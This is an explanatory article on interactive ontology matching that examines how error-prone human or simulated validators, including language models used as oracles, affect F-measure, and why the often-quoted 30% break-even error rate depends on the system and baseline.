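# Imperfect human validators: how errors, inconsistent answers and conflict warnings affect the value of expert feedback

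## What validators do and how the value of their feedback is measured

Many computer systems hand some of their decisions to a human expert. A program that links two medical vocabularies may ask a clinician whether two terms mean the same thing, and a company that trains a chatbot may pay people to pick the better of two replies. The expert is called a *validator*, and each answer is a *validation*. Validators make mistakes, so a system's operator needs to know whether the system is better off asking an expert who is wrong, say, three times in ten.

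The often-cited answer, that feedback helps up to about 30% errors, comes from research on *ontology matching*. An ontology is a formal vocabulary: the concepts of some field, their names and the relations between them, in a form that software can reason over. Two organisations that describe the same field rarely build the same ontology, so anyone who wants to combine their data has to work out which concept in one means the same as which concept in the other. Each proposed correspondence is a *mapping*. (The literature calls a set of mappings an alignment, which has nothing to do with AI alignment.)

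*Large-scale Interactive Ontology Matching* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2012) presented a matching program called LogMap 2. One test case paired the Foundational Model of Anatomy (FMA), with 78,989 concepts, and the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus (NCI), with 66,724. LogMap 2 first looks for shared words, which gives 19,151 candidate mappings for this pair, only about 14% of them correct. Further checks accept the safest candidates and reject more than 16,000 others. The expert then judges the remaining 852, which are not clear-cut.

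The paper's example of an ambiguous case is the FMA concept Ethmoid. The NCI thesaurus has both an Ethmoid bone and an Ethmoid artery, and the shared word makes each a candidate for equality with FMA's Ethmoid. Only one can be right, and anyone who knows that the ethmoid is a skull bone can immediately tell which.

### Three uses of a judgement

Suppose the expert sees "Ethmoid equals Ethmoid bone" and, through a slip, rejects it. The cost depends on what happens to the answer next.

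When an expert reviews the list of results after the program has finished, mistakenly rejecting a correct mapping removes only that mapping. Li, Dragisic and colleagues (2019), in *User validation in ontology alignment*, call this kind of review pure validation and contrast it with an interactive setting, in which the program asks the expert questions during matching.

In the interactive setting, the program can also use an answer to decide other items. For ambiguous pairs like the two Ethmoid mappings, LogMap 2 rejects one mapping if the expert accepts the other, and accepts one if the expert rejects the other. The slip therefore deletes the bone mapping and lets in the artery mapping, so one wrong answer causes two errors, which is called *error propagation*. When the answers are right, the same rule reduces the number of questions (from 852 to 585 for FMA and NCI). Users can switch the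 rule off, but an accepted mapping still eliminates any candidate that logically contradicts it, and the final consistency check still treats the expert's choices as fixed, even if that means deleting mappings the program had classed as reliable.

The third use of an expert's answer is as a label for training a model. JarvisOM, one of the matching systems that Li and colleagues compare, trains a group of classifiers on the expert's answers. It asks the expert about the pairs of concepts on which the classifiers disagree most, and at the end the classifiers generate the whole set of mappings. An answer about Ethmoid therefore changes what the classifiers learn and can change mappings that no expert reviewed, but it need not determine how Ethmoid itself is mapped.

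Developers of language models also use human judgements in this third way. A labeller sees two outputs for the same request and marks the better one, which creates a *preference label*. The developers use many such labels to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores outputs to predict which ones people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. A mistaken label does harm only through what the reward model learns from it. The harm may be very small if many correct labels outweigh the mistake, or large if the other labels contain the same mistake.

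### Precision, recall and F-measure

Experimenters score the system's output to find out whether feedback helped. In ontology matching, they compare the output with a *reference*, a set of mappings that people have agreed to treat as correct.

One of the LogMap 2 experiments is small enough to follow by hand. It matched LUCA, a lung cancer ontology of 395 concepts, to the NCI thesaurus. The reference held 89 mappings. LogMap 2, running without a validator, returned 77, and the published scores imply that about 63 of those were in the reference. *Precision* is the share of the output that is right, and *recall* is the share of the right answers that the system found:

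$$P = \frac{63}{77} \approx 0.82 \qquad R = \frac{63}{89} \approx 0.71$$

The *F-measure* is their harmonic mean:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 63}{77 + 89} \approx 0.76$$

The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A program that returned only a single correct mapping would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/89. Their ordinary average would be about 0.51, but the F-measure would be about 0.02.

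A validator's answers can move precision and recall in opposite directions. Rejecting a wrong mapping raises precision, but rejecting a correct one that the system would have kept lowers recall. Accepting a wrong mapping that the system would have dropped lowers precision.

### Error rate, kinds of error and inconsistency

A validator's *error rate* is the share of their answers that disagree with the reference. Experimenters can either measure it or set it. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues had no graphical interface for experts, so they wrote a *simulated validator* (called an oracle in the literature), a program that looks up the right answer in the reference and gives the wrong one with a chosen probability. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), a recurring public comparison of matching systems, adopted this method. Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues (2025) still set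 the error rate to 0, 10, 20 or 30% in *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*.

Other researchers have begun to use a language model instead of a human expert to answer the questions. Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2025) did so with LogMap in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, and da Silva, Revoredo and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT answer their interactive matcher's questions in *ALIN Results for OAEI 2025*.

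Validators with the same error rate can make different kinds of errors. A *random error* is equally likely on any item and independent of other mistakes; an expert who occasionally clicks the wrong button makes roughly this kind of error. A *systematic error* recurs on the same kind of item or is shared by many validators. For example, an expert who did not know that "hepatic" means "of the liver" would reject the mapping between FMA's Hepatic acinus and NCI's Liver acinus, along with every other mapping that pairs the two words. The OAEI's simulated validator makes only random errors, which Li and colleagues concede is unrealistic because some mappings are harder than others.

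A validator is *inconsistent* if she changes her answer when a question is repeated, or if her answers cannot all be true together, as when someone accepts both the bone and the artery as matches for Ethmoid. When each question has one right answer, inconsistency means that at least one answer is wrong. Consistent answers can also be wrong, since the expert who does not know the word "hepatic" may never contradict herself. The OAEI's simulated validator always gives the same answer to a repeated question, which the organisers call having a "fixed mind". Otherwise, a matching system could ask the same question several times and average out the errors.

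### Why the baseline is the same system without the validator

In the LUCA experiment, a perfect simulated validator raised the F-measure from 0.76 to 0.82 by answering 35 questions. A real expert will probably finish below 0.82, and the shortfall measures how much the expert's errors lower the result. But no perfect validator is available, so the expert should be compared with the program's automatic mode, and any final F-measure above 0.76 is an improvement. The *break-even error rate* is the error rate at which the system does equally well with or without the validator.

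The value of a validator's feedback therefore depends heavily on how the program handles the hard cases without a validator. Lushnei and colleagues report this for nine matching tasks. In the one that pairs mouse anatomy with human anatomy, LogMap set aside 259 uncertain mappings, of which 165 were correct and 94 were not. Its automatic mode accepts all of them, so it is wrong on 36%. A validator with a random error rate of 30% would be wrong on about 78 mappings instead of 94, which looks like a modest gain.

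The gain nearly disappears when measured by F-measure. If each answer decides only its own mapping, a validator with an error rate of *p* removes 94(1 − *p*) wrong mappings from the output but also loses 165*p* correct ones that the automatic mode would have kept. Combining these quantities with the published scores for the whole task gives a break-even error rate of about 31%. This is a rough estimate, not an experimental result, but it shows why a break-even rate means little unless we know both the baseline and the score used.

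Using a validator can also lower the F-measure in practice. In the task that pairs FMA with SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash validated 1,452 uncertain mappings. Its sensitivity and specificity (the shares of correct and of incorrect mappings that it judged rightly) imply that it misjudged about 36% of them, almost exactly the same share as the automatic mode. Yet the F-measure fell from 0.710 with the automatic mode to 0.694 with Gemini. Gemini accepted only 48% of the correct mappings among those cases, whereas the automatic mode had accepted 94%, so recall fell from 0.641 to 0.585. Precision rose by about as much, from 0.796 to 0.854, but recall was already the lower of the two, so its fall affected the F-measure more. Comparing Gemini only with a perfect validator would not have revealed this loss.

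Experts' time is scarce, so even a validator who beats the baseline may not improve the results enough to justify the effort. Li and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the improvement over the automatic process relative to the number of questions asked. At the break-even rate, there is no improvement, so the effort spent on every question is wasted.

The same logic applies to preference labels. A language model trained on them should be compared with the same model trained without them or on a cheaper signal instead.

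### When the reference is itself a judgement

These measures treat the reference as the truth. In ontology matching, the reference is usually the consensus of a panel of experts, and Li and colleagues doubt that it is a fair standard for judging a person. Concepts in two ontologies are seldom exactly equivalent, so whether they are close enough to match depends on the purpose and on how one reads both vocabularies. Li and colleagues therefore separate "genuine" errors, which come from a lack of expertise, from "false" errors, which a validator makes knowingly because she disagrees with the consensus. The score counts both as mistakes, although only genuine errors matter to someone validating mappings for her own use.

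In *Conference v2.0*, Cheatham and Hitzler (2014) examined a widely used OAEI reference for ontologies about academic conferences, which began as the majority opinion of three evaluators. They took the 168 mappings that at least one of 15 good matching systems had failed to reproduce and asked 13 people who knew both ontologies and conferences whether the two terms in each mapping meant the same thing. The majority upheld 106 of the 168. All 13 agreed on 9 mappings, and they split seven to six on 40. Individual experts had F-measures between 0.78 and 0.95 against the official reference.

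A validator who always gave the majority view of those thirteen people would disagree with the official reference on 62 of the 168 questions, an error rate of 37%. It would be odd to call her incompetent. Her error rate over the whole reference would be much lower, because Cheatham and Hitzler picked contested mappings, but those are also the mappings an interactive system is likely to send to an expert.

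One remedy is to record the disagreement. Cheatham and Hitzler built a version of the reference in which each mapping's confidence is the share of experts who accepted it, and the 2025 OAEI campaign includes a crowd-sourced reference based on the same principle. But the campaign's interactive experiments with the conference ontologies use the sharp version, in which every mapping is either right or wrong.

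A simulated validator takes its answers from the same reference that later scores the system, so its errors can't be differences of opinion. A 30% error rate in simulation is therefore not equivalent to a 30% error rate among human validators, because an unknown part of the human figure may be disagreement. Error and disagreement are even harder to tell apart in preference labels, because often the only reference for which reply is better is what other labellers chose.

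## The experiments behind the 30% figure

The 30% figure comes from a single table in the 2012 paper on LogMap 2. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues ran the program on five pairs of medical ontologies, first in automatic mode and then with a simulated validator in place of a human expert, set to several error rates. They then compared the F-measures.

### Five pairs of ontologies and a simulated expert

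The experiment began because engineers at Oxford were building LUCA, the lung cancer ontology, and wanted to link it to SNOMED CT, the reference vocabulary of Britain's National Health Service. Two of the five pairs therefore match LUCA to SNOMED CT (306,591 concepts) and to the NCI thesaurus. The other three match the large vocabularies to one another. The reference for the LUCA pairs was a curated set of mappings, and for the other three it was a cleaned version of the UMLS Metathesaurus, which links more than a hundred medical vocabularies.

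LogMap 2 works the same way in automatic and interactive mode until only the unclear candidates remain. It then settles them with its own heuristics in automatic mode, or asks the simulated validator about them in interactive mode. The validator's error rate is 0, 10, 20 or 30%. Any difference in the final F-measure therefore comes from the validator's answers and how the program uses them.

| Pair | Questions (perfect validator) | Automatic mode | Perfect validator | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
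|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCA–NCI | 35 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| LUCA–SNOMED CT | 126 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| FMA–NCI | 852 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| FMA–SNOMED CT | 1,595 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| SNOMED CT–NCI | 3,306 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

A perfect validator adds between three and six points of F-measure (a point is 0.01) over automatic mode, with an average of 4.6 across the five pairs. The average gain falls to 3.4 points at a 10% error rate, 2.0 at 20% and 0.4 at 30%. More than half of the gain is therefore lost at 20%, and almost all of it at 30%.

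Even the 0.4 is probably too generous, because one of the automatic scores doesn't fit the figures printed beside it. For LUCA and SNOMED CT, LogMap 2 returned 275 mappings against a reference of 337, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.72. Only 244 correct mappings would give both of those values after rounding, and then

$$F = \frac{2 \times 244}{275 + 337} \approx 0.80$$

and not 0.78. If the precision and recall are right, a validator with 30% errors makes this pair about two points worse, and the average gain over the five pairs is zero.

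SNOMED CT and NCI are the clearest example of breaking even. An expert who answered about 3,300 questions and got about 1,000 wrong would end up with an F-measure of 0.67, the same score the program gets without an expert.

Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues observed that the automatic results resemble those at 30% errors, and correctly inferred that interaction seems "beneficial if the human expert answers correctly more than 70% of questions". On their evidence, feedback stops being worth anything at an error rate of roughly 30%. The figure is easy to misread as meaning that an expert could get 30% of answers wrong and the system would still keep most of the benefit of her feedback.

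Results with equal F-measures can still differ in precision and recall. At 30% errors, precision was higher than in automatic mode for all five pairs, while recall was the same or lower. For LUCA and SNOMED CT, precision rose from 0.89 to 0.96 and recall fell from 0.72 to 0.66. Someone who mainly wants to keep wrong mappings out of a clinical system might accept lower recall for higher precision, which would put their break-even error rate above 30%. The rate would be lower for someone who needs as many correspondences as possible.

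The table also doesn't show that Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the erring validators only with LogMap 2's rule for ambiguous pairs switched off. Under that rule, described in the first section, rejecting one mapping lets in its rival, which is the most direct way for one wrong answer to cause two errors. The 30% figure therefore doesn't account for this effect. With the rule on, they report results only for a perfect validator, and these are weaker than with the rule off. For FMA and SNOMED CT, a perfect validator answered 946 questions and the F-measure was 0.70, the same as in automatic mode.

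Error-prone validators did better in a second test in the same paper. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues extracted more than 1,100 medium-sized modules from the NCI thesaurus (a module is a fragment that preserves the meaning of a chosen set of concepts) and matched each one to the whole of FMA. This resembles the LUCA case, where somebody wants to connect a small vocabulary to a very large one. On average, simulated validators with error rates up to 30% all beat automatic mode, so the break-even rate for these modules must be higher than 30%. The test didn't include higher error rates, and the paper shows the scores only as curves on a chart.

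The break-even rate varied even within this one paper and program. For FMA and SNOMED CT the gain had disappeared at 20%, while LUCA and NCI still had a gain of two points at 30%. Many of these differences are close to the rounding error of a table with two decimals, and the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs. The 30% figure is a fair summary of these data only as an approximation.

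### How 30% became 20%

Ivanova, Lambrix and Åberg were the first researchers to repeat the finding, and they did so accurately. In *Requirements for and Evaluation of User Support for Large-Scale Ontology Alignment* (2015), they reported that simulated interaction with a 30% error rate had led to the same results as matching without interaction.

OAEI's *Results for the Interactive Track* (2015) uses nearly the same sentence to introduce its own experiments with erring validators, and OAEI (2022) still uses it. Both use it to argue that there is room to improve the mappings by involving users, because 30% errors gave the same result as no interaction. That tie is not evidence that users help, so the argument also needs the results at lower error rates, where they did.

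In 2019, Li and six colleagues wrote twice that experiments had shown user validation to be beneficial "up to an error rate of 20%", not 30%, citing the LogMap 2 paper and a 2017 paper by Dragisic and colleagues. One of the six was Ernesto Jiménez-Ruiz, the first author of the LogMap 2 paper. They don't explain the change, but a possible reason is that 20% is the highest rate tested in the 2012 table at which none of the five pairs fell below automatic mode, while FMA–SNOMED CT fell below it at 30%.

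The two figures are therefore compatible, since the average benefit had vanished at 30% but there were still no losses at 20%. For a person deciding whether to employ a validator, 20% is the safer number, although it doesn't guarantee that her work will improve the results. At that rate, FMA–SNOMED CT showed no gain after about 1,600 questions. Li and colleagues also said that the exact threshold depends on the system and on how it uses the answers. This condition tends to be left out when they are quoted, but their own data show that it matters a lot.

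### The Interactive track

Those data come from the OAEI's Interactive track, which began in 2013 with a validator that was always right. In 2015 the organisers added error rates of 10, 20 and 30%. The track broadens the evidence from the LogMap 2 experiment, because developers enter their own programs and the organisers run each one with and without the validator. The program decides what to ask and when to stop. The validator answers every question, and the organisers' software counts the questions.

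In the first year with errors, the organisers ran each system three times on the smaller data sets and averaged the scores. From 2016 they ran each system ten times. They also began to let a program submit up to three competing mappings as a single request, since a person who sees them side by side can choose between them with little extra effort. Li and colleagues give the example of three mappings, each of which shares a concept with another: Muscle to Muscle, Muscle to Muscle Tissue, and Striated Muscle Tissue to Muscle Tissue.

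The validator's "fixed mind", which makes it repeat its first answer to any question, shapes all the results. Suppose instead that it drew a fresh error each time with probability *p*, and that the program asked three times and took the majority answer. The majority would be wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

which is about 22% when *p* is 30%. Five questions would bring it down to about 16%. A program that asked often enough could make the error rate nearly irrelevant, and the track would end up measuring patience. One entrant, ServOMBI, does repeat itself. With a perfect validator it made 2,136 requests about 1,128 mappings, and gained nothing from the repetition.

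The assumption that an expert never changes an answer fits some human mistakes better than others. An expert who misunderstands a term will probably misjudge it again, but one who clicked the wrong button would probably correct the mistake if asked a second time. Li and colleagues concede that letting programs repeat a question would not be unrealistic, but they excluded it because it would have made the effect they wanted to measure harder to isolate.

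The experiments also spread errors evenly over all mappings, which Li and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Programs such as LogMap deliberately select the unclear cases, so an expert who would be right about 95% of all the mappings between two vocabularies could still be wrong about 30% of those she is asked about. The error rates in these experiments refer to the questions asked, so a general test of the expert's competence can't substitute for them.

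No one in the Interactive track has measured how often real people err. The LogMap 2 paper concluded that the main remaining challenge was a pilot study with users and interfaces suited to them, and the track has not addressed it. The track can establish how a program responds to a given number of evenly scattered mistakes. Lushnei and colleagues have since used the same simulated validators, with error rates from 0 to 30%, as a benchmark for language models that answer LogMap's questions. This comparison has the same weakness, because a model's mistakes may not be evenly scattered either.

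### Six systems on the same anatomy task

Li and colleagues publish the results for the Anatomy data, which pair an ontology of the adult mouse (2,744 concepts) with the human anatomy part of the NCI thesaurus (3,304 concepts). The table below uses each system's latest entry between 2015 and 2018. The last column is estimated by linear interpolation between the two error rates whose published scores fall on either side of the automatic score.

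| System | Automatic mode | Perfect validator | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors | Estimated break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML (2018) | 0.941 | 0.956 | 0.948 | 0.939 | 0.929 | 18% |
| LogMap (2018) | 0.877 | 0.909 | 0.892 | 0.880 | 0.872 | 24% |
| XMap (2018) | 0.895 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.897 | above 30% |
| ALIN (2018) | 0.756 | 0.902 | 0.854 | 0.815 | 0.770 | above 30% |
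| ServOMBI (2015) | 0.752 | 0.763 | 0.711 (printed as 0.659) | 0.659 | 0.597 | 2% |
| JarvisOM (2015) | 0.169 | 0.755 | 0.684 | 0.601 | 0.493 | above 30% |

All six systems do better with a perfect validator than with none. ServOMBI does worse than with no validator when the error rate reaches 10%, AML when it reaches 20% and LogMap when it reaches 30%. ALIN, XMap and JarvisOM still benefit at 30%, though JarvisOM performs so poorly in automatic mode that almost any feedback improves it.

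The ServOMBI entry needs a correction. Li and colleagues print an F-measure of 0.659 at 10% errors, next to a precision of 0.996 and a recall of 0.553. Those two values give

$$F = \frac{2 \times 0.996 \times 0.553}{0.996 + 0.553} \approx 0.711$$

The printed number is the same as the F-measure at 20% errors, where it agrees with the precision and recall, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong row. The correction reduces the loss at 10% errors from nine points to four, but the corrected F-measure of 0.711 is still well below the 0.752 that ServOMBI reaches on its own. It is also slightly below the 0.72 that Li and colleagues note ServOMBI would have scored by accepting every candidate it asked about.

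XMap's place among the winners is no sign that it copes well with wrong answers, because it makes little use of its validator. It sends its validator 35 questions and gains 0.002 from the answers, whatever the error rate. At a 30% error rate, the validator wrongly accepts nine mappings on average, but XMap's output grows by less than one mapping, so most of those wrong answers evidently never reach the output.

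ALIN gains nearly 15 points from a perfect validator but only 1.4 points at 30% errors. This small remaining gain doesn't show that ALIN tolerates errors, because nine-tenths of the benefit has gone.

The other systems also lose much of the benefit at low error rates. LogMap gains 3.2 points from a perfect validator and 1.5 from one who is wrong 10% of the time, while AML's gain falls from 1.5 points to 0.7. An expert with 90% accuracy therefore gives both systems about half the benefit of a perfect one, which is much less than the phrase "beneficial up to 20%" might suggest.

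At a 20% error rate, it is unclear whether LogMap does better or worse with a validator than in its automatic mode. In Li and colleagues' table, the 2015 version scores 0.884 with a validator and 0.880 in automatic mode. The OAEI organisers wrote in 2015 that the validated version scored lower, probably because they had removed some trivial mappings before scoring the Anatomy results. OAEI (2016) reported a tie at the same error rate. Since the difference is only a few thousandths and its direction changes with the scoring, it is best treated as zero, which puts LogMap's break-even rate on this task somewhere between 20 and 25%.

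### The same systems on other data

All six programs matched the same two ontologies, so the differences between them must come from the programs, but the data matter too. The 2015 campaign also used the Large Biomedical data set, six tasks of different sizes drawn from FMA, SNOMED CT and NCI, the same vocabularies as in the three large pairs of 2012. On these tasks, LogMap scored 3.2 points higher with a perfect validator than in automatic mode. With 30% errors, it scored 5.7 points lower than with the perfect validator, or about 2.5 points below automatic mode. In 2012, LogMap 2 with 30% errors had roughly matched its automatic mode on those vocabularies. The comparison is loose, because the tasks and the program's version were not identical and the organisers ran each task only once. Still, it doesn't support treating 30% as a fixed threshold, even for LogMap.

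In that experiment, the validator received 27,436 questions from LogMap and 10,217 from AML over the six tasks. AML gained 2.6 points from perfect answers but performed slightly worse than its automatic mode at a 30% error rate.

ServOMBI, the system most sensitive to validator errors on the Anatomy data, tolerated them better on the ontologies about academic conferences. A perfect validator raised its F-measure there by about 20 points. It scored below automatic mode only at a 30% error rate, where the gap was about five points. Its break-even error rate was therefore near 2% on Anatomy and above 20% on the conference ontologies.

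### Editions after 2018

The organisers have kept the design almost unchanged since then. In the track's instructions (OAEI, 2023), they warn developers that asking many questions of a user who makes mistakes may do harm. Fewer developers now enter. LogMap and ALIN were the only entrants in 2022 and again in 2025.

In 2018, ALIN still gained from a validator with a 30% error rate on the Anatomy data. By 2022, its automatic F-measure had risen from 0.756 to 0.835, and its score with a perfect validator had risen to 0.952. But OAEI reported that a 30% error rate lowered that score by about 12.5 points, to roughly 0.83, just below the automatic score. On the conference ontologies, too, ALIN now did worse with a 30% error rate than without a validator.

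The 2025 campaign produced these F-measures, with the break-even rate estimated in the same way as before:

| System and data | Automatic mode | Perfect validator | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors | Estimated break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN, Anatomy | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.909 | 0.887 | 0.865 | 8% |
| LogMap, Anatomy | 0.880 | 0.912 | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.873 | 21% |
| ALIN, Conference | 0.665 | 0.790 | 0.708 | 0.635 | 0.574 | 16% |
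| LogMap, Conference | 0.686 | 0.723 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.680 | 18% |

A validator with 30% errors does not help in any of the four rows. One with 20% errors helps only LogMap on the Anatomy data, and only by 0.001. On current evidence, even the cautious version of the claim is too optimistic for three of these four combinations.

LogMap's results on the Anatomy data have hardly changed since 2015, but ALIN's break-even rate on the same data has dropped from above 30% to about 8%. The rate dropped because ALIN's automatic mode improved more than its performance with a poor validator. Between 2018 and 2025, its F-measure rose from 0.756 to 0.913 in automatic mode and from 0.770 to 0.865 with 30% errors. The automatic mode's gain may be partly due to ChatGPT, which da Silva and colleagues had brought in to answer the program's questions. An expert who is wrong three times in ten would have raised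 ALIN's F-measure slightly in 2018 but lowered it by nearly five points in 2025.

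## Why the tolerable error rate differs between systems

ALIN's break-even rate fell even though the simulated validator worked in the same way throughout, so the tolerable error rate depends on more than the validator. It depends mainly on how often the program would have been wrong about the same questions without her.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a program refers $N$ cases to a validator and would get a share $d$ of them wrong if it decided them itself. The validator gets a share $e$ wrong, and each answer decides only its own case. Her answers then change the number of right decisions by

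$$N(1-e) - N(1-d) = N(d-e)$$

A validator helps only if her error rate $e$ is lower than $d$, the program's error rate on the cases it refers to her. The program's accuracy on other cases is irrelevant. A program that is right about 95% of all mappings may be right about only half of the few it refers, and then a validator who errs 40% of the time still helps.

Lushnei and colleagues publish enough detail to work out $d$ for LogMap. For nine matching tasks, they report how many of the referred mappings were correct, and what shares of the correct and the incorrect ones LogMap's automatic mode and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged rightly. The error rates below follow from those figures. (NCIT is the NCI thesaurus; DOID, OMIM and ORDO are vocabularies of diseases.)

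| Task | Mappings referred | LogMap's own error rate | Gemini's error rate | F-measure, automatic | F-measure, with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse–human anatomy | 259 | 36% | 12% | 0.880 | 0.898 |
| NCIT–DOID | 856 | 57% | 24% | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| OMIM–ORDO | 399 | 54% | 10% | 0.592 | 0.626 |
| SNOMED–FMA (body) | 988 | 58% | 25% | 0.607 | 0.632 |
| SNOMED–NCIT (neoplasms) | 1,305 | 44% | 27% | 0.691 | 0.701 |
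| SNOMED–NCIT (pharmacology) | 557 | 47% | 24% | 0.711 | 0.719 |
| FMA–NCI | 885 | 28% | 28% | 0.829 | 0.828 |
| FMA–SNOMED | 1,452 | 37% | 36% | 0.710 | 0.694 |
| SNOMED–NCI | 2,578 | 33% | 19% | 0.743 | 0.751 |

The same program has a break-even error rate of 28% on one task and 58% on another, measured by the number of correct decisions. The F-measure rises on all seven tasks where Gemini's error rate is clearly lower than LogMap's, but on neither of the two where their error rates are about equal.

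The rule also accounts for two of the break-even rates that the previous section estimated by interpolation on the Anatomy data. After 240 questions to a perfect validator, AML's output in 2018 contained about 20 more correct mappings and 20 to 25 fewer wrong ones than in automatic mode. AML's own decisions had therefore been wrong on 16 to 20% of the questions (the printed precision and recall give slightly different counts), which is consistent with the interpolated break-even rate of 18%.

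ServOMBI consults its validator on 1,128 mappings, but a perfect validator removes only about 36 wrong ones from its output, because its automatic mode already handles most of the others correctly. A validator who errs 10% of the time wrongly rejects almost 100 correct mappings in the process. This is why ServOMBI's break-even error rate on these data was only about 2%.

### Why the F-measure can give a different answer

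The rule counts every wrong decision as equally bad, but the F-measure does not. Let $T$ be the number of correct mappings in the output, $O$ the size of the output and $G$ the size of the reference, so that $F = 2T/(O+G)$. If the program adds one more mapping that has a probability $q$ of being correct, the F-measure rises (on average) only if

$$\frac{2(T+q)}{O+G+1} > \frac{2T}{O+G} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{F}{2}$$

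Maximizing the number of correct decisions means accepting a mapping only if it is more likely right than wrong. Maximizing the F-measure means accepting any mapping whose probability of being correct is above $F/2$, where $F$ is the F-measure, and this threshold never exceeds one half. With an F-measure of 0.70, the threshold is 0.35, so a mapping with a 40% chance of being correct is worth keeping.

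Wrongly rejecting a correct mapping lowers the F-measure about $(2-F)/F$ times as much as accepting a wrong one. The ratio is 1.8 when the F-measure is 0.71 and only 1.1 when it is 0.94.

This explains the result in the first section for FMA and SNOMED CT, where Gemini lowered the F-measure even though it judged slightly more mappings correctly than LogMap did. Compared with the automatic mode, Gemini's answers removed about 390 wrong mappings and about 383 correct ones, a net gain of about seven correct decisions. But removing a correct mapping here lowers the F-measure 1.8 times as much as removing a wrong one raises it. The formula therefore predicts a drop of about 1.3 points, close to the 1.6 that Lushnei and colleagues measured.

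Two validators with the same error rate can therefore improve the results by different amounts. On the mouse and human data, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8b, a small model that runs on a laptop, both misjudged between 21 and 22% of the referred mappings. Gemini accepted 99% of the correct mappings and 59% of the wrong ones. Qwen was stricter, accepting 76% of the correct mappings and 18% of the wrong ones. By the same arithmetic, Gemini's answers should add 1.1 points to the F-measure and Qwen's 0.8. The measured gain for Gemini was 1.2 points. Lushnei and colleagues did not run the whole matching process with Qwen.

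The correction also lowers the break-even rate wherever the program accepts by default. This is why the first section's estimate for the mouse and human data was about 31%, below LogMap's own error rate of 36% on the referred mappings.

### The mix of questions

A validator with a 20% error rate is right 80% of the time overall, but the share of correct answers can be far from 80% among the yeses or the noes alone.

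In 2018, AML put 240 proposed mappings to a perfect validator, and 51 of them were correct. A validator who errs 20% of the time would accept about 41 of the 51. She would also wrongly accept about 38 of the 189 incorrect ones. Only 41 of her 79 yeses, or 52%, would be right. In general, if a share $p$ of the proposals is correct,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{p(1-e)}{p(1-e) + (1-p)e}$$

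Li and colleagues measured 0.52 in the actual runs, the same as the formula. Her noes were right 94% of the time.

ServOMBI's questions have the opposite mix, because it submits every candidate it finds and 955 of the 1,128 are correct. If the validator errs 10% of the time, a yes is right 98% of the time and a no about 62%. At a 30% error rate, a no is right about three times in ten, so ServOMBI would classify more candidates correctly if it treated each no as a yes.

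Including a mapping raises the expected F-measure only if its probability of being correct is above $F/2$. AML's F-measure is about 0.94, so a yes that adds a mapping is useful if it is right more than 47% of the time. At a 20% error rate, such a yes is right 52% of the time, just above the threshold. At 30%, it is right only about 38% of the time, and each mapping added this way lowers the score on average. For ServOMBI, accepting every candidate gives an F-measure of 0.72, so a no that deletes a mapping has to be right more than 64% of the time. At a 10% error rate, it is right only 62% of the time, so ServOMBI scored slightly lower with this validator than it would have by accepting every candidate.

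The mix of correct and incorrect mappings can also change between versions of a program. LogMap's questions on the Anatomy data included 287 correct mappings in both 2015 and 2018, but the number of incorrect ones rose from 303 to 877. For a validator with a 10% error rate in both years, the share of acceptances that were correct fell from 89% to 74%. Judging her by that share would wrongly suggest that she had become careless.

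### When one wrong answer causes several wrong decisions

The calculations so far assume that each answer decides only its own case. Programs often infer further decisions from an answer, which reduces the number of questions they need to ask but means that one wrong answer can cause several wrong decisions.

In LogMap 2, a wrong acceptance can lead to further errors during the final consistency check. This repair step deletes mappings until no contradictions remain, but it treats the expert's choices as fixed. In automatic mode, it instead protects the mappings that the program itself classed as reliable.

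In an example of a contradiction from the same paper, the NCI thesaurus lists Bronchoscopist as an occupation, and LUCA lists Bronchoscopy as a procedure. A reliable mapping equates LUCA's Procedure with NCI's Procedure, which is a clinical activity, and in the NCI thesaurus nothing can be both an occupation and a clinical activity. Equating Bronchoscopist with Bronchoscopy would therefore create a concept that can have no members. LogMap 2 discards this pair before anyone sees it, but some contradictions emerge only when several accepted mappings are combined. If one of those mappings is an expert's mistake, the repair cannot remove it and may delete a correct mapping instead, such as the one between the two Procedures.

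When exactly one of two rival mappings is correct, LogMap 2's ambiguity rule turns one wrong answer into two wrong decisions. A validator with error rate $e$ therefore causes $2e$ wrong decisions on average. She would cause the same number if she answered a separate question about each mapping, and the rule saves her one question.

The rule's main weakness is that it can turn a right answer into an error. If neither rival is correct, the rule accepts one when the validator rightly rejects the other, and if both are correct, it deletes one when the validator accepts the other. Even with a perfect validator, the rule lowered the F-measure by one to four points on all five pairs of ontologies in the 2012 experiment.

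JarvisOM relies most heavily on inference. On the Anatomy data, it asks only seven or eight questions and uses the answers to train classifiers, which then produce more than a thousand mappings. At a 30% error rate, the validator gave on average fewer than two wrong answers per run, yet the F-measure fell from 0.755 to 0.493. If each answer had affected only its own mapping, two mistakes would have lowered the F-measure by about 0.001. The output size also varied erratically, from 1,168 mappings with a perfect validator to 2,045 at a 20% error rate and 1,502 at 30%. These are averages over three runs, so the exact values are unreliable, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

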